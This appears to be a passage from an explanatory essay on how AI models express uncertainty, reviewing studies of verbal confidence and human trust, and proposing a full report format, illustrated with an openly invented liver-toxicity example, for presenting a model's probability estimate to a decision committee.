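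The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a model uses stronger terms for higher values, with a penalty for terms it never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its terms closely matched the probability ranges experts assign to them. It scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models nearly always chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", however tightly the probabilities clustered. Giving them the exact central value and a measure of the clustering didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic.

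The uncertainty scores may make the models look worse than they are. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Also, even the widest test list had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, according to the formula that generated the lists. There was therefore little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", but a model that never used the term lost marks.

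Even so, this task doesn't require a language model, because a few lines of ordinary software can print the range and look up the matching term in a published table the same way every time.

A model's wording can still help indicate whether its answer is right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares confidence inferred from wording with stated numbers and token probabilities, and recommends the wording as a practical tool. But someone must convert the wording into numbers and check them against many outcomes, which a committee reading one answer can't do.

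### What readers do with a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's reliability from its explanations. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's own probability, which the researchers read from its tokens.

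In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. They mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROCs show (guessing would give 0.5).

| Model and questions | Model's token probability | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
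| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimates. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set harder for the models than an ordinary one. Participants who expected a model's usual accuracy would then have overestimated its accuracy on this set, much as a calibrated model's probabilities become too high when the base rate falls. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROCs, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

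In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in long, short or minimal explanations. The 179 participants trusted the answers less when the wording expressed less certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's token probability by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched. Participants' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but no participant used a system that matched its wording this way.

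More accurate trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and got 51% of the questions right, about the same as GPT-3.5's 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, so a panel of toxicologists might do better on a question about the liver.

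*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured decisions directly. Its 184 participants each answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answers. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. They called a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round.

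The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23) when its confidence labels were calibrated, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when they were miscalibrated. People often accepted wrong advice labeled high-confidence, and they were especially reluctant to accept correct advice labeled low-confidence.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a real system could achieve. In the calibrated cases, the advice was always right when the label was high and always wrong when it was low, so the labels had perfect discrimination as well as good calibration. Each participant saw eight calibrated labels and seven miscalibrated ones, so overall the labels contained almost no information, yet people followed them. The calibrated and miscalibrated cases used different puzzles in a fixed order, which may account for some of the difference.

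Participants rated the advice 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. The difference between calibrated labels (2.21) and miscalibrated ones (2.09) was much smaller. A company that designs its system to please users may therefore be tempted to make it sound more certain than it should.

These experiments show that an accurate confidence phrase can improve decisions and that a misleading one does little good. Neither experiment gave readers an AI system's confidence as a number or a range, so they don't show whether either format works better than a phrase. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people interpret percentages differently, with some treating 75% as high confidence and others as medium. Hart and colleagues list the effect of different formats on decisions as a question for future research.

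Reporting a number and a range therefore helps the committee decide. It can compare 28% with its 20% threshold, which it can't do with "medium", and it can use the range to judge whether further evidence might change the decision. But ranges also have drawbacks. Hart and colleagues note that people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance of 20–40%, and that readers may fixate on one end of a range. They recommend giving a central estimate with the range.

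### Turning "the model says 90%" into a report

Suppose the committee hears only that the model's output for liver damage is 90%. The table shows what a complete report would contain. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Event, time limit and conditions | In compound A's first human trial, at least 2 of 40 volunteers have liver enzymes above three times the normal upper limit within 28 days, at doses of up to 50 mg a day |
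| Probability and range | 21%, with a 95% range of 8% to 45% |
| Base rate | 10% (4 of 40 earlier compounds in the same chemical family) |
| Model, prompt, date and runs | Model M, version 3.1, 1 October 2026; full prompt attached; 30 runs with a median of 90%, ranging from 84% to 94% |
| Evidence supplied | Molecular structure and one 28-day rat study; no web search; no human data on this compound |
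| Past accuracy and where it was measured | 100 compounds from other families, half of them toxic, with the same version and prompt; the model gave 90% to 35 of the 50 toxic compounds and 15 of the 50 harmless ones |
| Known differences from this case | New chemical family with a much lower base rate; no test of the model on this family |
| Person answerable | The head of toxicology, by name, who chose the comparison group and approved the correction |
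| What would change the figure | A liver-cell test: a clean result would lower it to 9%, and a bad result would raise it to 48% |

The 21% is the model's 90% after the base-rate correction used in the earlier example of a safer chemical family. The range is wide mainly because the base rate depends on only four toxic compounds. The report should also state the correction's main assumption, that the model separates toxic from harmless compounds as well in this family as it did in the others.

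A forecast should state the exact event, because nobody could later score one as vague as "damages the liver". Hart and colleagues ask for the outcome, population, region, period and any conditions. They also advise giving no more precision than the evidence supports, usually one or two significant figures. Even with two figures, readers shouldn't treat 21% as different from 20%.

The spread of the runs and the range of the probability need separate entries, because the spread shows only how consistently the model repeats itself. In the example, the runs differ by only 10 percentage points. The runs are still worth recording, since *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that the share of repeated runs giving the same answer was the best calibrated of the measures it tested.

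The report names a person because people made the choices that lowered the figure from 90% to 21%. Someone chose these 40 compounds as the comparison, and the committee may want to ask why. If the compound later harms volunteers, investigators will also need to know who approved the figure.

The last row follows a rule in ICD 203 that analysts should name the signs that would change their judgement. In the example, 70% of toxic compounds and 20% of harmless ones fail the liver-cell test. If the test's errors are unrelated to the model's, a pass multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.3/0.8 and a fail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, which gives the 9% and 48% in the table.

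This row could change the committee's decision. At a 21% risk, the committee would narrowly choose to buy the full study for 1. If it runs the cell test first, it can skip the study after a clean result and buy it after a bad one. This lowers the average cost to about 0.61, excluding the test itself, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than about 0.39. A committee that believed the 90% figure would see no use for the test, since even a clean result would leave the risk at 77%. It would buy the full study immediately, or perhaps abandon a compound that is probably harmless.

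The first line of the report could read, "There is a 21% chance (95% range 8% to 45%) that compound A will cause the defined liver effect in its first trial, and a 79% chance that it will not." The standards differ on whether to give both chances. Hart and colleagues would give the general public only the more likely outcome, here "79% certain" that the effect won't occur. That would be a poor choice for this committee because it sounds reassuring when the risk is above the threshold. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both, since people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

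### If decision-makers read only the number

Busy people may well read the first figure and ignore the rest. A longer document isn't a solution, because longer explanations made people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

The first figure should therefore be the one that does the least harm if it is the only one someone reads. In the example, that is the corrected 21%, with its range in the same sentence. The 90% belongs further down, with the record of the runs. EFSA similarly layers its communications, with a short message for general readers, more explanation for informed readers and the full assessment for specialists.

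The other entries are useful even if the committee never reads them. An exact event and date let someone score the forecast later, which adds to the model's record. The version and prompt let another analyst repeat the runs. To fill in the table, the analyst also has to look for a base rate and a record of accuracy before the meeting. If there is no relevant record and no other sound basis for a probability, the analyst should write in the first line that the probability is unknown, so that someone who reads only that line doesn't come away with a number.

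Written rules may not be enough to make this happen, if the account of ICD 203 in The Cipher Brief is typical. A company could build the table into its software, so that it releases a probability only after someone has completed every entry. Filling in the table needn't take long for routine work. Chemists who rank 500 molecules with one model and one prompt can write a single report for the whole batch, because most of the entries are the same for every molecule.

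The same rules should apply to human advisers. If the AI system's estimate comes with a range of 8% to 45% and a consultant says 10%, the committee may prefer the consultant because that answer seems more certain. Asking the consultant for a range, a base rate and a record of past forecasts would make the comparison fairer.

We don't yet know whether the full format leads to better decisions, but a company could test this cheaply using old cases with known outcomes. It could give some reviewers only the number and others the full report, then compare the losses their choices would have caused.
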